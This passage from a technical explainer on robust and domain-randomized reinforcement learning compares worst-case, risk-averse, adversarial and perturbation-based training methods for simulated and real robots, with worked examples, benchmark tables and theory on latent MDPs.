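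Training on the worst twentieth instead of the worst tenth, which leaves 12 episodes for each update, raised the 5th percentile by 44 points but lowered every other figure in the table. The results also don't change steadily as the fraction shrinks. Training on the worst half gave a lower 10th percentile than training on everything, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

Rajeswaran and colleagues also trained a policy with ε = 0.1 while holding the torso mass at 6 and varying only the other three parameters. The policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when the mass also varied in training. Training on the bad cases for some parameters can thus partly protect a policy against errors in others.

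### Taking the worst next state

Mankowitz and colleagues apply the minimum inside the Bellman target. Their agent acts only in the training simulator. For each recorded state and action, the simulator also computes the next state under each of a few perturbed settings, three in most of their experiments. The critic then evaluates all of these next states. The robust version trains on the lowest value,

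target = r + γ min over i of Q(s′_i, a′_i)

and the "soft-robust" version trains on their mean. With a reward of 1 and next states worth 80, 76 and 70, the robust target is 1 + 0.99 × 70 = 70.3, and the soft-robust one is about 75.6. An ordinary critic that saw only the state worth 80 would use 80.2.

The minimum applies to each transition separately, so the worst pole length may change from step to step, as in a rectangular uncertainty set. The soft-robust target averages over next states, which amounts to redrawing the parameters at every step. Its objective therefore differs from that of ordinary randomization, which draws them once per episode.

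The researchers trained on nine simulated control tasks, with five runs per method, and tested each policy on three perturbations not used in training. The robust version beat ordinary training on all nine tasks. The soft-robust version beat ordinary training on every task except Cheetah, a running task, but did not beat the robust version. Giving the ordinary agent three times as many episodes did not help.

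They compared their method with plain averaging on two of the tasks, balancing a cart-pole and swinging up a pendulum. For plain averaging, three copies of the agent each acted in one of the three perturbed simulators, and the algorithm averaged their errors. Both the robust and soft-robust versions scored significantly higher than plain averaging.

The test probably favoured optimizing for the worst case. The pendulum's training lengths were 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres and its test lengths were 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7, so every test pendulum was longer than any used in training. If longer pendulums are harder to swing up, the worst case in training is usually the longest pendulum, which is also the closest to the test lengths. Averaging gives that pendulum only a third of the weight. Results improved further when the researchers moved the longest training length closer to the test lengths. Testing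 on lengths both above and below the training range would have been fairer to averaging, as would training on a continuous range of lengths instead of three.

### Training against an adversary

A fixed list of perturbed models may miss the ones that hurt a particular policy most. Adversarial training finds them with a second neural network, the adversary, whose reward is the negative of the policy's. In Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, or RARL, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, the adversary pushes the robot with forces of limited size. On the hopper it pushes the foot. Training alternates between two stages:

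1. Hold the adversary fixed, and train the policy to earn a high return while the adversary pushes.
2. Hold the policy fixed, and train the adversary to find pushes that lower the return.

The forces resemble the random ones of the previous section, but the adversary times and aims them to do damage.

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary interfere with the policy's commands instead. In one version, the adversary's action replaces the policy's with probability α. In the other, the machine carries out a mixture of the two:

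executed action = (1 − α) × policy's action + α × adversary's action

Suppose the policy commands +10 volts, the adversary chooses −10, and α is 0.1. Under replacement, the motor receives −10 volts one time in ten and +10 otherwise. Under mixing, it always receives +8 volts. The researchers liken replacement to a sudden push and mixing to a constant opposing force, such as additional weight. They prove that replacement is a special case of a robust Markov decision process with a rectangular uncertainty set. Neither version needs access to the simulator's parameters.

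Tessler and colleagues report that their policies also improved without any perturbation. This improvement seems to depend on the adversary's strength. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024) trained policies against the mixing adversary on three tasks. With α = 0.01, returns in the training simulator matched those of ordinary training. With α = 0.2, they fell sharply on some tasks, including the hopper, but in most of the test environments the policies lost less when the robot's mass changed. Because no single α suited every task, their method adjusts α during training according to the distance between the adversary's action and the policy's.

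A third kind of adversary sets the simulator's parameters directly. In M2TD3, a 2022 method, the critic estimates the return from these parameters as well as the state and action. The adversary shifts the parameters to lower that estimate, and the policy changes its actions to raise it. M2TD3 is the method most directly comparable to plain averaging because both can train over the same parameter ranges.

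### Benchmark comparisons

*RRLS*, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), compared plain averaging with all of these adversaries except the replacement version. The study used five simulated robots, each with three uncertain parameters that varied over wide ranges. The hopper's ground friction, for example, ran from 0.1 to 3.0 around a default of 1.0. All methods built on the same underlying algorithm and trained for five million steps with ten random seeds. The study then tested every policy on a uniform grid of parameter values and recorded its worst and average returns.

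They rescaled the results so that training with fixed parameters scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1 on each robot. The averages over the five robots were:

| Training method | Worst case | Average case |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Plain averaging | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Action-mixing adversary | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Plain averaging and M2TD3 each did better on the measure they optimize. M2TD3's worst-case improvement over the baseline was about twice averaging's, while averaging's mean improvement was 68% larger than M2TD3's. Worst-case scores varied widely between robots. Averaging scored 1.07 on the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, and 0.86 on the hopper, but only 0.06 on the four-legged ant. On a humanoid that has to stand up, the spread between seeds was more than three times M2TD3's advantage over the baseline, so the results on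 that robot don't support a conclusion.

Of the other two adversaries, RARL improved the worst case on every robot but lowered the average return on three of the five. The action-mixing adversary made both measures worse overall than training without any perturbation. It never changes the simulator's default mass or friction, which may explain why it prepared the robots so badly for these tests.

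Robust Gymnasium followed in 2025 and can disturb observations, actions and rewards as well as the transition model. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, extends Robust Gymnasium's interface and covers more algorithms. Its main comparison includes 14 robust and 6 standard methods under 220 perturbations, with five training seeds for each method. The robust methods led by 10.3 points under the mildest perturbations and by 5.1 under the strongest, on a scale where a random policy typically scores 0 and an expert or reference policy 100. For the walking and hopping robots, the strongest perturbations set gravity, body dimensions or motor strength to 0.6 or 1.4 times the default.

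In a separate set of tests on the hopper, plain averaging performed best under changed dynamics and delayed actions. Its lead extended beyond the training range. Training varied gravity, body dimensions and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times their defaults, while the tests included a motor at 0.8 times its default strength and sideways shoves of 60 newtons.

Part of the winning policy's lead in this ranking, however, may come from its learning algorithm, SAC, rather than from averaging. RARL ran on two other algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and SAC-type methods generally scored higher on the walking and hopping robots. SAC also rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied, and the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that this reward by itself gives some robustness to changed dynamics.

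### When averaging holds its own

If one policy is close to the best possible on every perturbed model, the mean, the tail measures and the minimum will all select it. Zouitine and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why averaging matched M2TD3 on the half-cheetah, even in the worst case. The robot is naturally well balanced, even with a different mass or friction, so there are few severe failures to guard against in training. In Rajeswaran and colleagues' experiment, the hopper could fall, and the tail measure made a large difference.

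Averaging is also easier to optimize, so it can produce a better policy than a method that has a better objective but doesn't get close to the optimum in training. It learns from every episode, while EPOpt with ε = 0.1 simulates 240,000 steps per update and uses at most 24,000 of them. Adversarial training updates two networks with opposing objectives, so improving one can undo progress in the other, and it can settle on a pair of strategies that does not solve the worst-case problem. On a two-legged walker in *RRLS*, averaging learned quickly from the beginning, whereas RARL stabilized only towards the end of the five million steps.

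The minimum is also sensitive to the edges of the uncertainty set, and a wider set generally makes the policy more cautious. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) reports that a worst-case method struggled on the simulated ant, and conjectures that the parameter ranges were too wide. They included an ant with almost no mass or friction, which moves chaotically whatever the policy does. Such a model can dominate training when the objective is the minimum, although no policy can do much to improve the result and no real robot resembles it. When the objective is the mean, the model has little influence on the choice between policies because it lowers every policy's average return by about the same amount.

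None of these objectives accounts for anything that the return leaves out. Chen and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, using the same underlying algorithm for each method. The policy trained with plain averaging succeeded in 99.6% of episodes, as often as the best alternative, SPiDR, but it never stayed within the limit on joint strain. SPiDR trains on randomized models with an explicit limit on strain, and adds a penalty wherever the models' predictions of the next state differ. Its policy stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes.

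An engineer can check whether averaging is good enough by running the trained policy over a grid of parameter values and looking at the lowest returns. If they are acceptable, a more cautious objective offers little benefit within that range. Otherwise, the averaged policy is still a useful starting point, since EPOpt optimizes the average for 100 rounds before focusing on the bad cases.

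## Perturbing recorded transitions without altering the simulator

The methods described so far change the simulator's settings or interfere with the machine while it runs. An engineer who can do neither can still alter the recorded next state s′ when calculating the Bellman target. Queeney and Benosman's Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty (RAMU) method does this.

### From one recorded step to a training target

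RAMU repeats six steps:

1. Run the current policy in the training environment and store every record (s, a, r, s′).
2. Pick a batch of stored records. For each one, draw n random vectors x with one entry per coordinate of the state, each entry uniform between −2ε and 2ε.
3. For each draw, compute an altered next state, coordinate by coordinate: s̃′ = s + (s′ − s)(1 + x).
4. Compute the Bellman target r + γ Q(s̃′, a′) for each draw, where a′ is the action the policy picks in the altered state.
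5. Sort the n targets from worst to best and combine them with the weights of a risk measure, such as the Wang transform.
6. Train the critic towards the weighted sum, use the critic to improve the policy, and return to step 1.

An entry of 0.1 in x means the coordinate changes by 10% more than it did in the record. The average size of an entry is ε, so ε = 0.1 alters the recorded changes by 10% on average and 20% at most. (This ε is unrelated to the fraction of bad cases in CVaR.) Because the formula scales the recorded change, the same ε works for coordinates in metres and in radians.

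Suppose a coordinate moved from 2.0 to 2.5 and ε is 0.1. The altered next state is 2.0 + 0.5(1 + x), which lies between 2.4 and 2.6. Suppose also that the reward is 1, that the critic values a next state of 2.5 at 80, and that this value falls by 50 for each unit the coordinate increases, perhaps because the cart is nearing the end of its track. Five invented draws give these targets:

| x | Altered next state | Critic's value | Bellman target | Wang weight, η = 0.75 |
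|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 2.58 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 0.46 |
| 0.10 | 2.55 | 77.5 | 77.7 | 0.23 |
| 0.00 | 2.50 | 80.0 | 80.2 | 0.15 |
| −0.08 | 2.46 | 82.0 | 82.2 | 0.10 |
| −0.18 | 2.41 | 84.5 | 84.7 | 0.06 |

The weighted sum is 78.3. The plain mean is 80.2, the same as the target without perturbation. The extra work is evaluating the critic five times instead of once and sorting five numbers.

Queeney and Benosman designed RAMU for tasks with a safety limit. The environment reports a cost of 1 whenever the machine breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, and the expected total cost must stay within a budget. A second critic estimates future costs. Its targets use the same altered states but give the most weight to the highest cost. RAMU's estimates of both reward and safety are therefore pessimistic.

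### Why altered targets change the policy

A short derivation, which is not in Queeney and Benosman's paper, shows what the perturbation does to the critic. Write V(s′) for the value of the next state, and Δ = s′ − s for the recorded change in one coordinate. If V is smooth, then for small x

V(s′ + Δx) ≈ V(s′) + V′(s′) Δ x + ½ V″(s′) Δ² x²

where V′ is the slope of the value function and V″ its curvature. The mean of x is 0 and its variance is (2ε)²/3 = 4ε²/3, so averaging over x gives

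V(s′) + ⅔ ε² Δ² V″(s′)

The slope term is gone, leaving only the curvature term. Near a peak, such as the narrow range of angles in which a pole balances, V″ is negative, so averaging lowers the target slightly. For example, if the value falls by one point within 0.1 of its peak, V″ is −200, and the target drops by a third of a point when ε = 0.1 and Δ = 0.5.

Risk-averse weights keep the slope in the result. For a value function that is a straight line over the range of altered states, the Wang transform with η = 0.75 and many draws gives

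V(s′) − 0.81 ε |Δ V′(s′)|

In the example, the slope is −50 and the penalty is 0.81 × 0.1 × 25, or about 2 points, close to the result from the five draws. The penalty is proportional to ε and the curvature term to ε², so the risk-averse version has a much larger effect when perturbations are small.

The critic thus assigns a lower value to actions after which a small error in the motion would greatly reduce the return. A policy trained against this critic brakes earlier or stays further from the edge, although it has never trained on a machine that moves differently. The penalty also grows with Δ, so in states where the value is steep, it discourages fast motion more than slow motion.

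### An equivalent worst-case problem

The derivation applies only to smooth values and small perturbations. Queeney and Benosman prove something more general. Let μ be the distribution over perturbed models that the random draws define. Their theorem states that the risk-averse return of a policy equals

min over β in 𝒰 of E_p∼β [ J(π, p) ]

where 𝒰 is a set of reweighted versions of μ. An imaginary opponent may make bad models more likely than μ does, within limits that depend on the risk measure, and the policy maximizes its average return against the worst choice. The same holds for safety, with the opponent choosing the weights that maximize the expected cost.

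In the earlier example of five equally likely models with returns 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10, CVaR over the worst 40% lets the opponent multiply each model's weight by at most 1/0.4, from 0.2 to 0.5. The opponent lowers the average return most by putting 0.5 on each of the two worst models, which gives 4, the CVaR. Under the Wang transform with η = 0.75, the opponent can put at most 0.46 on any one model, at most 0.69 on any two together, and so on for larger groups.

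Sorting and weighting the targets gives the same answer as computing the opponent's choice and avoids the difficulty of training against an adversary. Queeney and Benosman also prove that each exact update multiplies the critic's largest error by at most γ, as in an ordinary Bellman equation, so standard training methods apply.

The guarantee covers only reweightings of models that μ already contains. With ε = 0.1, no reweighting includes a machine whose motion differs from the recorded motion by more than 20% in any coordinate. The guarantee again assumes rectangularity, meaning that the opponent chooses anew at every state and action. The theorem also applies to the exact risk measure, which the algorithm only estimates from n draws and a neural-network critic.

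The algorithm also differs from the theorem if the training environment is noisy. The theorem averages over the noise before applying the risk measure, but the algorithm applies the weights to altered copies of a single recorded next state. Its targets are therefore somewhat more pessimistic on average than the theorem's.

### Five tasks on altered robots

Queeney and Benosman tested RAMU on five simulated tasks: swinging up a cart-pole, and walking and running with both a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. Each task had a safety rule, which limited the cart's position, the speed of the walker's joints or the angles of the four-legged robot's joints. The researchers made each rule about as strict as possible without reducing the reward that standard training could earn. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step. The safety budget was 100, so a policy could break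 the rule in a tenth of the steps on average.

Every method used the same underlying algorithm, which raises the reward while the estimated cost is within budget and otherwise lowers the cost. Each trained for a million steps with five random seeds. The researchers then changed one physical parameter of the robot and ran ten episodes per policy at each setting. They compared RAMU with two versions of parameter randomization. One varied the parameter that the tests would change, over the middle half of the test range, and the other varied a different parameter:

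| Robot | Parameter changed in tests | Default | Test range | Matched randomization | Mismatched randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Pole length | 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.875 to 1.125 | Pole mass, 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Walker | Torso length | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.40 | Friction, 0.40 to 1.00 |
| Four-legged robot | Torso density | 1,000 | 500 to 1,500 | 750 to 1,250 | Friction, 1.00 to 2.00 |

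RAMU used ε = 0.10 and n = 5, and trained only at the default values. It was also compared with the replacement version of Tessler and colleagues' adversary, which replaced 5% of the policy's actions during training with ones meant to raise the cost. The table's second column gives the share of cases, across all tasks and test settings, in which a policy stayed within the safety budget. Rewards and costs are relative to standard training.

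| Method | Within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU, Wang transform | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU, plain mean | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Matched randomization | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Mismatched randomization | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Perturbing the recorded transitions raised the share of safe cases by 29 percentage points without any data from an altered robot. Most of that came from the perturbation itself, since the plain mean already added 23 points. This is more than expected from the small curvature term, but the derivation assumed a smooth value function, and the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the limit. Much of the gain probably comes from recorded steps that end just inside the limit. Some of their perturbed versions end outside it, so even the plain mean raises the predicted cost there.

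Matched randomization earned the highest reward, 1.14 against RAMU's 1.08, but it had the advantage of training on half the test range, with robots that behaved consistently throughout an episode. Almost all of the benefit disappears when the engineer randomizes the wrong parameter. RAMU does not require the engineer to guess which parameter to randomize, and it satisfied the safety limit at least as often as both versions of randomization on four of the five tasks. The adversary was about as safe overall as RAMU, doing better with the four-legged robot and worse on the other three tasks.

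These results come from simulators, and each test changed only one parameter. Queeney and Benosman tried values of ε from 0.05 to 0.20 on the two running tasks and found that larger values made the policies safer but lowered their rewards. They chose 0.10 as a compromise after seeing results across the altered robots, so the setting was not entirely independent of the tests. Using more than five draws did not meaningfully improve the results.

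### Searching for the worst nearby state

RAMU draws perturbations at random and gives more weight to the bad ones. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) presents a more pessimistic method, which searches directly for the worst perturbation. It defines an uncertainty set with optimal transport, which measures the distance between two distributions as the lowest total penalty for moving probability from one to the other. The engineer sets the penalty for moving it between any two states. The paper uses the squared relative change in the recorded motion, averaged over coordinates. If a coordinate changes by 0.50 in the recorded transition and by 0.51 in the perturbed one, the relative change is 0.02 and the penalty is 0.0004.

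The set contains every transition model within a given distance of the training environment's model. Searching it directly is impractical, but Queeney and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, moving each recorded next state to a single suitable new state gives the same worst-case value, so it is enough to find a function that moves the states. A small neural network takes in s, a and s′ and outputs a percentage change δ for each coordinate. The altered state is s + (s′ − s)(1 + δ), which is RAMU's formula with a learned δ in place of the random x. Training adjusts this network to lower the critic's value while keeping the typical change near 2%. A second network alters states to raise the predicted cost.

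Two per cent is much less than RAMU's 10%, but the settings aren't directly comparable. In a state with many coordinates, random changes partly cancel in their effect on the value, whereas the network's changes all push it in the same direction.

On the same five tasks, the transport method stayed within the safety budget in 87% of cases, with a relative reward of 1.06 and a relative cost of 0.34. Its safety advantage over RAMU was statistically significant, but the small difference in reward was not. An adversary that controlled 10% of the actions stayed within the budget in 88% of cases, but its relative reward was 0.95, lower than that of standard training. On the four-legged robot, the adversary also had the highest costs of any method during training, because it made the robot actually break the safety rules. The transport method had the lowest costs because it changes only the calculation.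 Combining it with a second safety algorithm raised the share of safe cases from 62% to 92%, so the improvement doesn't depend on one algorithm.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, search without a second network. They start at the recorded next state and take ten small steps in whichever direction lowers the critic's value, never leaving a small box around the starting point. For a box that extends a distance ε in every coordinate, an earlier method used the approximation

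lowest value in the box ≈ V(s′) − ε × (sum of the absolute slopes of V at s′)

This is again a penalty on steep values, except that it doesn't depend on how far the state moved during the step.

The search relies on the critic's slopes, which can be badly wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore also penalize steep slopes while training the critic. On a simulated four-legged ant at its default mass and friction, where ordinary training earned 6,340, the results depended strongly on the size of the box:

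| ε | Search only | Search and smooth critic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6,347 | 7,011 |
| 0.003 | 5,998 | 6,985 |
| 0.005 | 5,696 | 5,822 |
| 0.007 | 469 | 6,942 |
| 0.01 | 181 | 3,076 |

Increasing ε from 0.005 to 0.007 ruined the policies trained with the search alone. The researchers then changed the ant's mass and friction by up to 80%. In the worst of the most extreme settings, the policy from ordinary training scored 4,005, the best policy with the search alone scored 3,904, and the best policy with both the search and a smooth critic scored 4,223. The search alone therefore did not make the policy more robust on this robot. The experiment did not test a smooth critic without the search, so the smoothing may account for the whole improvement.

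Chen and colleagues also trained a policy for a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, and had the robot trot with loads of 2 and 4 kilograms that were absent from training. The policy's actions changed less abruptly than those of an ordinarily trained policy in all six combinations of load and speed, but it followed the commanded speed more accurately in only three.

### Reweighting next states, or moving them

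Much of the theory of robust reinforcement learning measures the distance between transition models with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(p ‖ p₀) = E_s′∼p [ log ( p(s′) / p₀(s′) ) ]

Here p₀ is the training environment's distribution over next states and p is an alternative. The uncertainty set contains every p with a divergence of at most δ. There are infinitely many, but a known formula reduces the search to a single number β:

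min E_p [ V(s′) ] = max over β ≥ 0 of { −β log E_s′∼p₀ [ exp(−V(s′)/β) ] − βδ }

The only distribution on the right-hand side is the training environment's, so in principle data from that environment are enough to compute it. In the earlier example, the pole falls with probability 0.1, and a fallen pole is worth 0 and an upright one 80, so the expected value is 72. With δ = 0.044, the maximum is at β ≈ 99 and the worst-case value is 64, which is the expected value for a pole that falls with probability 0.2.

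The opponent can only make existing outcomes more or less likely, because if p gives any probability to a next state that p₀ rules out, p/p₀ is infinite and so is the divergence. If the simulator is deterministic and the pole always stays upright, the expression in braces becomes 80 − βδ, which is largest at β = 0, so the worst-case value is 80 however large δ is. A Kullback-Leibler set around a deterministic simulator contains only that simulator. Optimal transport has no such restriction and lets the opponent move a next state from 2.50 to 2.51, with a penalty for the move.

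With noise in the simulator, the protection depends on how much noise there is. Ramesh, Sessa and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces*, assume that every transition includes Gaussian noise, which gives all nearby next states some probability. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the value function is a straight line, the formula works out to

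V − σ √(2δ) |V′|

where V is the value at the average next state. This resembles RAMU's penalty on steep values, with the simulator's noise in place of the recorded change. As σ shrinks to zero, so does the penalty. RAMU also does no more than reweight, but it first creates a spread of next states to reweight.

Ramesh and colleagues also study sets defined by total variation distance, which behave differently again. In a deterministic simulator, such a set with radius ρ lets the opponent send the machine to the worst possible state with probability ρ, however far away that state is. The target becomes

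r + γ [ (1 − ρ) V(s′) + ρ min V ]

The last term is the same for every state and action, so it does not affect which policy is best in a task that never ends early. The only remaining effect is a lower discount factor, which falls from γ = 0.99 to about 0.94 when ρ = 0.05. This makes the policy more short-sighted, with no special treatment of states where small errors matter.

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, apply the Kullback-Leibler formula to a fixed set of a million recorded transitions, with no further access to the environment. Estimating the expectation inside the logarithm requires several next states for the same state and action, but when states are continuous, the data almost never contain the same pair twice. They train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that generates random samples resembling its training data, to produce several plausible next states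 for each pair. A second network predicts the best β for each state and action. With this second network, training on a pendulum task took 4.7 minutes, compared with 260 minutes when the algorithm solved for β separately each time.

The resulting policies tolerated changes better than those trained with SAC, the ordinary algorithm on which the method builds. When a simulated lunar lander lost 20% of its engine power, the new method earned an average reward of 240, and every other method earned less than 180. With a 30% loss, it earned 9.8 times as much as SAC, but rewards on this task can be close to zero or negative, which makes ratios misleading. On the half-cheetah, the new method kept its reward above 6,300 as the damping of the back leg's joints varied by up to 50%, while SAC's fell below 5,950. These results use values of δ that the researchers chose for each task by comparing the robustness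 of the resulting policies.

These results are also puzzling, because in the standard pendulum and half-cheetah simulators the state and action fully determine the next state. A Kullback-Leibler set around either simulator would therefore add no other next states. The autoencoder, however, generates a spread of next states even where the simulator has none, and the formula can reweight that spread. The robustness on these tasks therefore probably comes from the generative model's errors. If so, it should depend on the choice of generative model, and to some extent it does. On the pendulum, Cui and colleagues got similar results from autoencoders of several sizes and from a much slower diffusion model, but a normalizing flow gave unstable results even when the pendulum was unchanged.

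### Pessimistic planning after training

Recorded transitions can also train a model of the environment itself, which takes in a state and an action and predicts the next state. An adversary can then attack the predictions. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this only after training has finished. They keep the ordinary policy, value function and learned model, and add a planner that runs whenever the policy has to act:

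1. Propose sequences of actions, starting from those the policy would choose.
2. Use the learned model to predict where each sequence leads. After every predicted step, move the next state a small distance in the direction that lowers its value.
3. Stop predicting as soon as several separately trained copies of the model disagree by more than a threshold.
4. Shift the proposals towards the sequences with the best pessimistic return, repeat a few times, and carry out the first action.

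An engineer can therefore set the level of robustness while the policy is in use, and change it without retraining. The method also needs only 125,000 steps of data from the training environment for the simulated hopper and 15,000 for Reacher, a two-jointed arm.

With the planner, return fell less when the researchers changed the hopper's torso mass or friction, or the arm's damping or gear ratio. Planning without the pessimistic shifts usually improved robustness only a little, but on the arm it accounted for a good part of the improvement. Without the stopping rule, the planner found action sequences that exploited errors in the learned model, and in a test on the arm it did worse than the original policy.

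Herremans and colleagues acknowledge that their planner has no theoretical guarantee when it predicts more than one step ahead. It lowers the ordinary value of each next state, because a robust value function would require robust training. With one predicted step, this equals a single robust Bellman update. Speed is a more immediate problem. One decision for the hopper took 0.09 seconds on a fast graphics card with 20-step predictions, whereas the Go2 policy described above acts every 0.02 seconds. The main experiments used 40-step predictions.

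### What the perturbation formula misses

RAMU's formula multiplies the recorded change, so it cannot move a coordinate that did not change. Consider a cart rolling at constant speed because the motor's force balances friction. With 10% more friction the real cart would slow down, but the recorded change in velocity is zero, so every altered version of it is also zero. Likewise, if a robot's foot stands still in the simulator, no draw makes it slip. When ε is 0.1, the formula multiplies every change by a number between 0.8 and 1.2, so it also never reverses a motion. The transport method of Queeney and colleagues uses the same formula and has the same limitations. Chen and colleagues search a box around the next state, which can move a coordinate that stood still.

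Changing the coordinates independently can also produce physically impossible states. A foot that has just reached the floor may end up below it. Simulators often store an angle as its cosine and sine, whose squares must add up to 1. If a pole turns from 0 to 0.1 radians and the draws are −0.2 for the cosine and 0.2 for the sine, the squares add up to 1.006, which matches no angle. The critic still returns a number for such a state, but it has never trained on one, and this problem grows with the size of the perturbation.

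Engineers can exclude some state coordinates from the perturbation. When Cui and colleagues added noise to the robot arm's state in their tests, they did not perturb the sines and cosines. Of the 70 entries in the Go2's state, 43 are commands, clock signals and the policy's own recent actions. A real disturbance cannot change these, and Chen and colleagues exclude them from the search. Deciding which coordinates to exclude takes some knowledge of the system, but much less than choosing ranges for its physical parameters.

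A more basic limitation, shared by any noise redrawn at every step, is that the errors do not persist. If a cart is 10% heavier than in training and friction is negligible, a given force changes its velocity by 9% less at every step. RAMU can reproduce this for a single step by drawing −0.09 for the velocity and 0 for the position, but it draws again for every recorded transition. With ε = 0.1, the total of 100 equal velocity changes typically differs from the recorded total by only about 1.2%, compared with 9% for the heavier cart.

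Risk-averse weights partly make up for this. In the straight-line case, their effect is the same as making every change about 8% larger or smaller than recorded, whichever is worse, so the errors add up over the episode. But rectangularity allows the direction to switch from one state to the next, as if the cart were heavy when it needed to brake and light when it needed to stay put. RAMU's critics don't take x as an input. In principle, a critic that did could evaluate one perturbation that lasts for a whole episode, much as M2TD3's critic takes the simulator's parameters as input.

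RAMU nevertheless made policies safer on robots with lasting changes, such as a longer pole or a denser torso. Keeping a safety margin against brief errors evidently gives a policy some protection against persistent ones too. But even a policy with memory could not learn from these records to recognize a heavier body and adjust to it, because every recorded episode comes from the same robot.

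## Memory, and what can be proved when the real system is in the sampled set

When the simulator's parameters are drawn once per episode, a policy with memory can use the early steps to infer them, then adjust for the rest of the episode. A policy without memory responds to the same state in the same way whatever the parameters are, so it has to compromise between them.

### Two worlds with reversed steering

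Suppose a vehicle has to move right at each of 100 steps and earns 1 for every correct move. After each move it returns to the same spot, so its current state does not show how its steering works. In world A the steering works normally. In world B it is reversed, so the command "left" moves the vehicle right. The simulator picks one world with equal probability at the start of each episode. The best possible return in either world is 100.

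| Policy | Return in A | Return in B | Average | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always steer right | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Choose at random | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Steer right once, then keep or reverse the command | 100 | 99 | 99.5 | 1 |

The policy in the last row remembers which way its first command moved the vehicle, and loses at most one point.

Without memory, a policy that steers right with probability q has an expected return of 100q in world A and 100(1 − q) in world B, so its average over the two worlds is 50 whatever q is. Plain averaging therefore can't distinguish the random policy (q = 1/2) from one that fails completely in one of the worlds. Maximizing the minimum return would select the random policy, but that policy still gives up half the reward.

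Memory helps only if the steering stays the same. If the simulator picked a new world at every step, earlier moves would carry no information about the next one, and every policy would average 50. Earlier steps are equally uninformative about any parameter that changes independently at each step. Training then takes place in the single averaged environment p̄ described earlier. If its state is fully visible, the best action depends only on that state and the number of steps left, so memory gives no advantage. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends redrawing parameters on the timescale at which they vary in reality. For example, a robot's load might change between episodes and the wind every few seconds.

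Visual randomization can need a different schedule. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that changing the background and camera position in every frame worked better on a real robot than changing them once per episode, by up to about 13% for the background. This is unsurprising, because a policy has to ignore the background but has to adapt to a reversed steering wheel.

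### The latent MDP and the reduction lemma

In the 2021 paper that defines the sim-to-real gap, Chen and colleagues model randomized training as a latent Markov decision process, or latent MDP. It consists of M environments that share their states, actions, rewards and starting state but have different transition models. Each episode runs for H steps in one environment, drawn at random at the start. The agent observes the states but not which environment it is in, and its policy may use everything that has happened so far in the episode.

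The analysis makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the real system is one of the M environments, although nobody knows which. The second is that training finds the policy with the highest average return over all M environments, with each equally likely.

It is hard to say what that policy actually does, so the researchers compare it with a simpler policy whose behaviour they can analyse. Their reduction lemma states that if some policy has a gap of at most C in each of the M environments, the policy that is best on average has a gap of at most MC in any of them. The proof takes four steps:

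1. The simpler policy's M gaps are all at most C, so their average is at most C.
2. The best achievable return in each environment doesn't depend on which policy the engineer trains. The policy with the highest average return therefore has the lowest average gap, which is also at most C.
3. The M gaps of that policy add up to at most MC.
4. None of these gaps is negative, because no policy can beat the best achievable return. So no single gap can exceed their sum, MC.

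In the steering example, the policy with memory has C = 1, and M is 2, so the best policy on average loses at most 2 points in either world. If training is limited to policies without memory, choosing at random gives C = 50, and the lemma's bound on the gap rises to 100. "Always steer right", which ties for the best average, has exactly that gap in world B. The factor M therefore reflects a real drawback of averaging, which can sacrifice performance in one environment to improve it in others.

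### How the gap grows with the length of an episode

To use the lemma, Chen and colleagues need a policy that does well in every environment. They assume that the numbers of states and actions are finite, and that an agent that knows its environment can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. (This D is a number of steps, not the parameter distribution of earlier sections.) They prove three upper bounds, which hold up to a constant factor:

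| Set of environments | Upper bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| M separable environments | D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴ |
| Any M environments | D √(M³ H log(MH)) |
| An infinite set | D √(d H log(HN)) / ν(ε) + Lε |

In the separable case, any two environments have at least one state and action for which their next-state probabilities differ noticeably. The minimum difference is δ, measured by summing the absolute differences in probability over all next states. S is the number of states. The comparison policy takes two candidate environments, travels to a state where they differ, tries the action that distinguishes them many times, and rules out the candidate that fits the results worse. After at most M − 1 rounds, one candidate remains, and the policy behaves optimally for it until the end of the episode.

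The loss from identifying the environment barely depends on the episode length H, so the bound grows only logarithmically with H. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) tightens the bound's growth from (log H)³ to log H by removing H from the squared logarithm.

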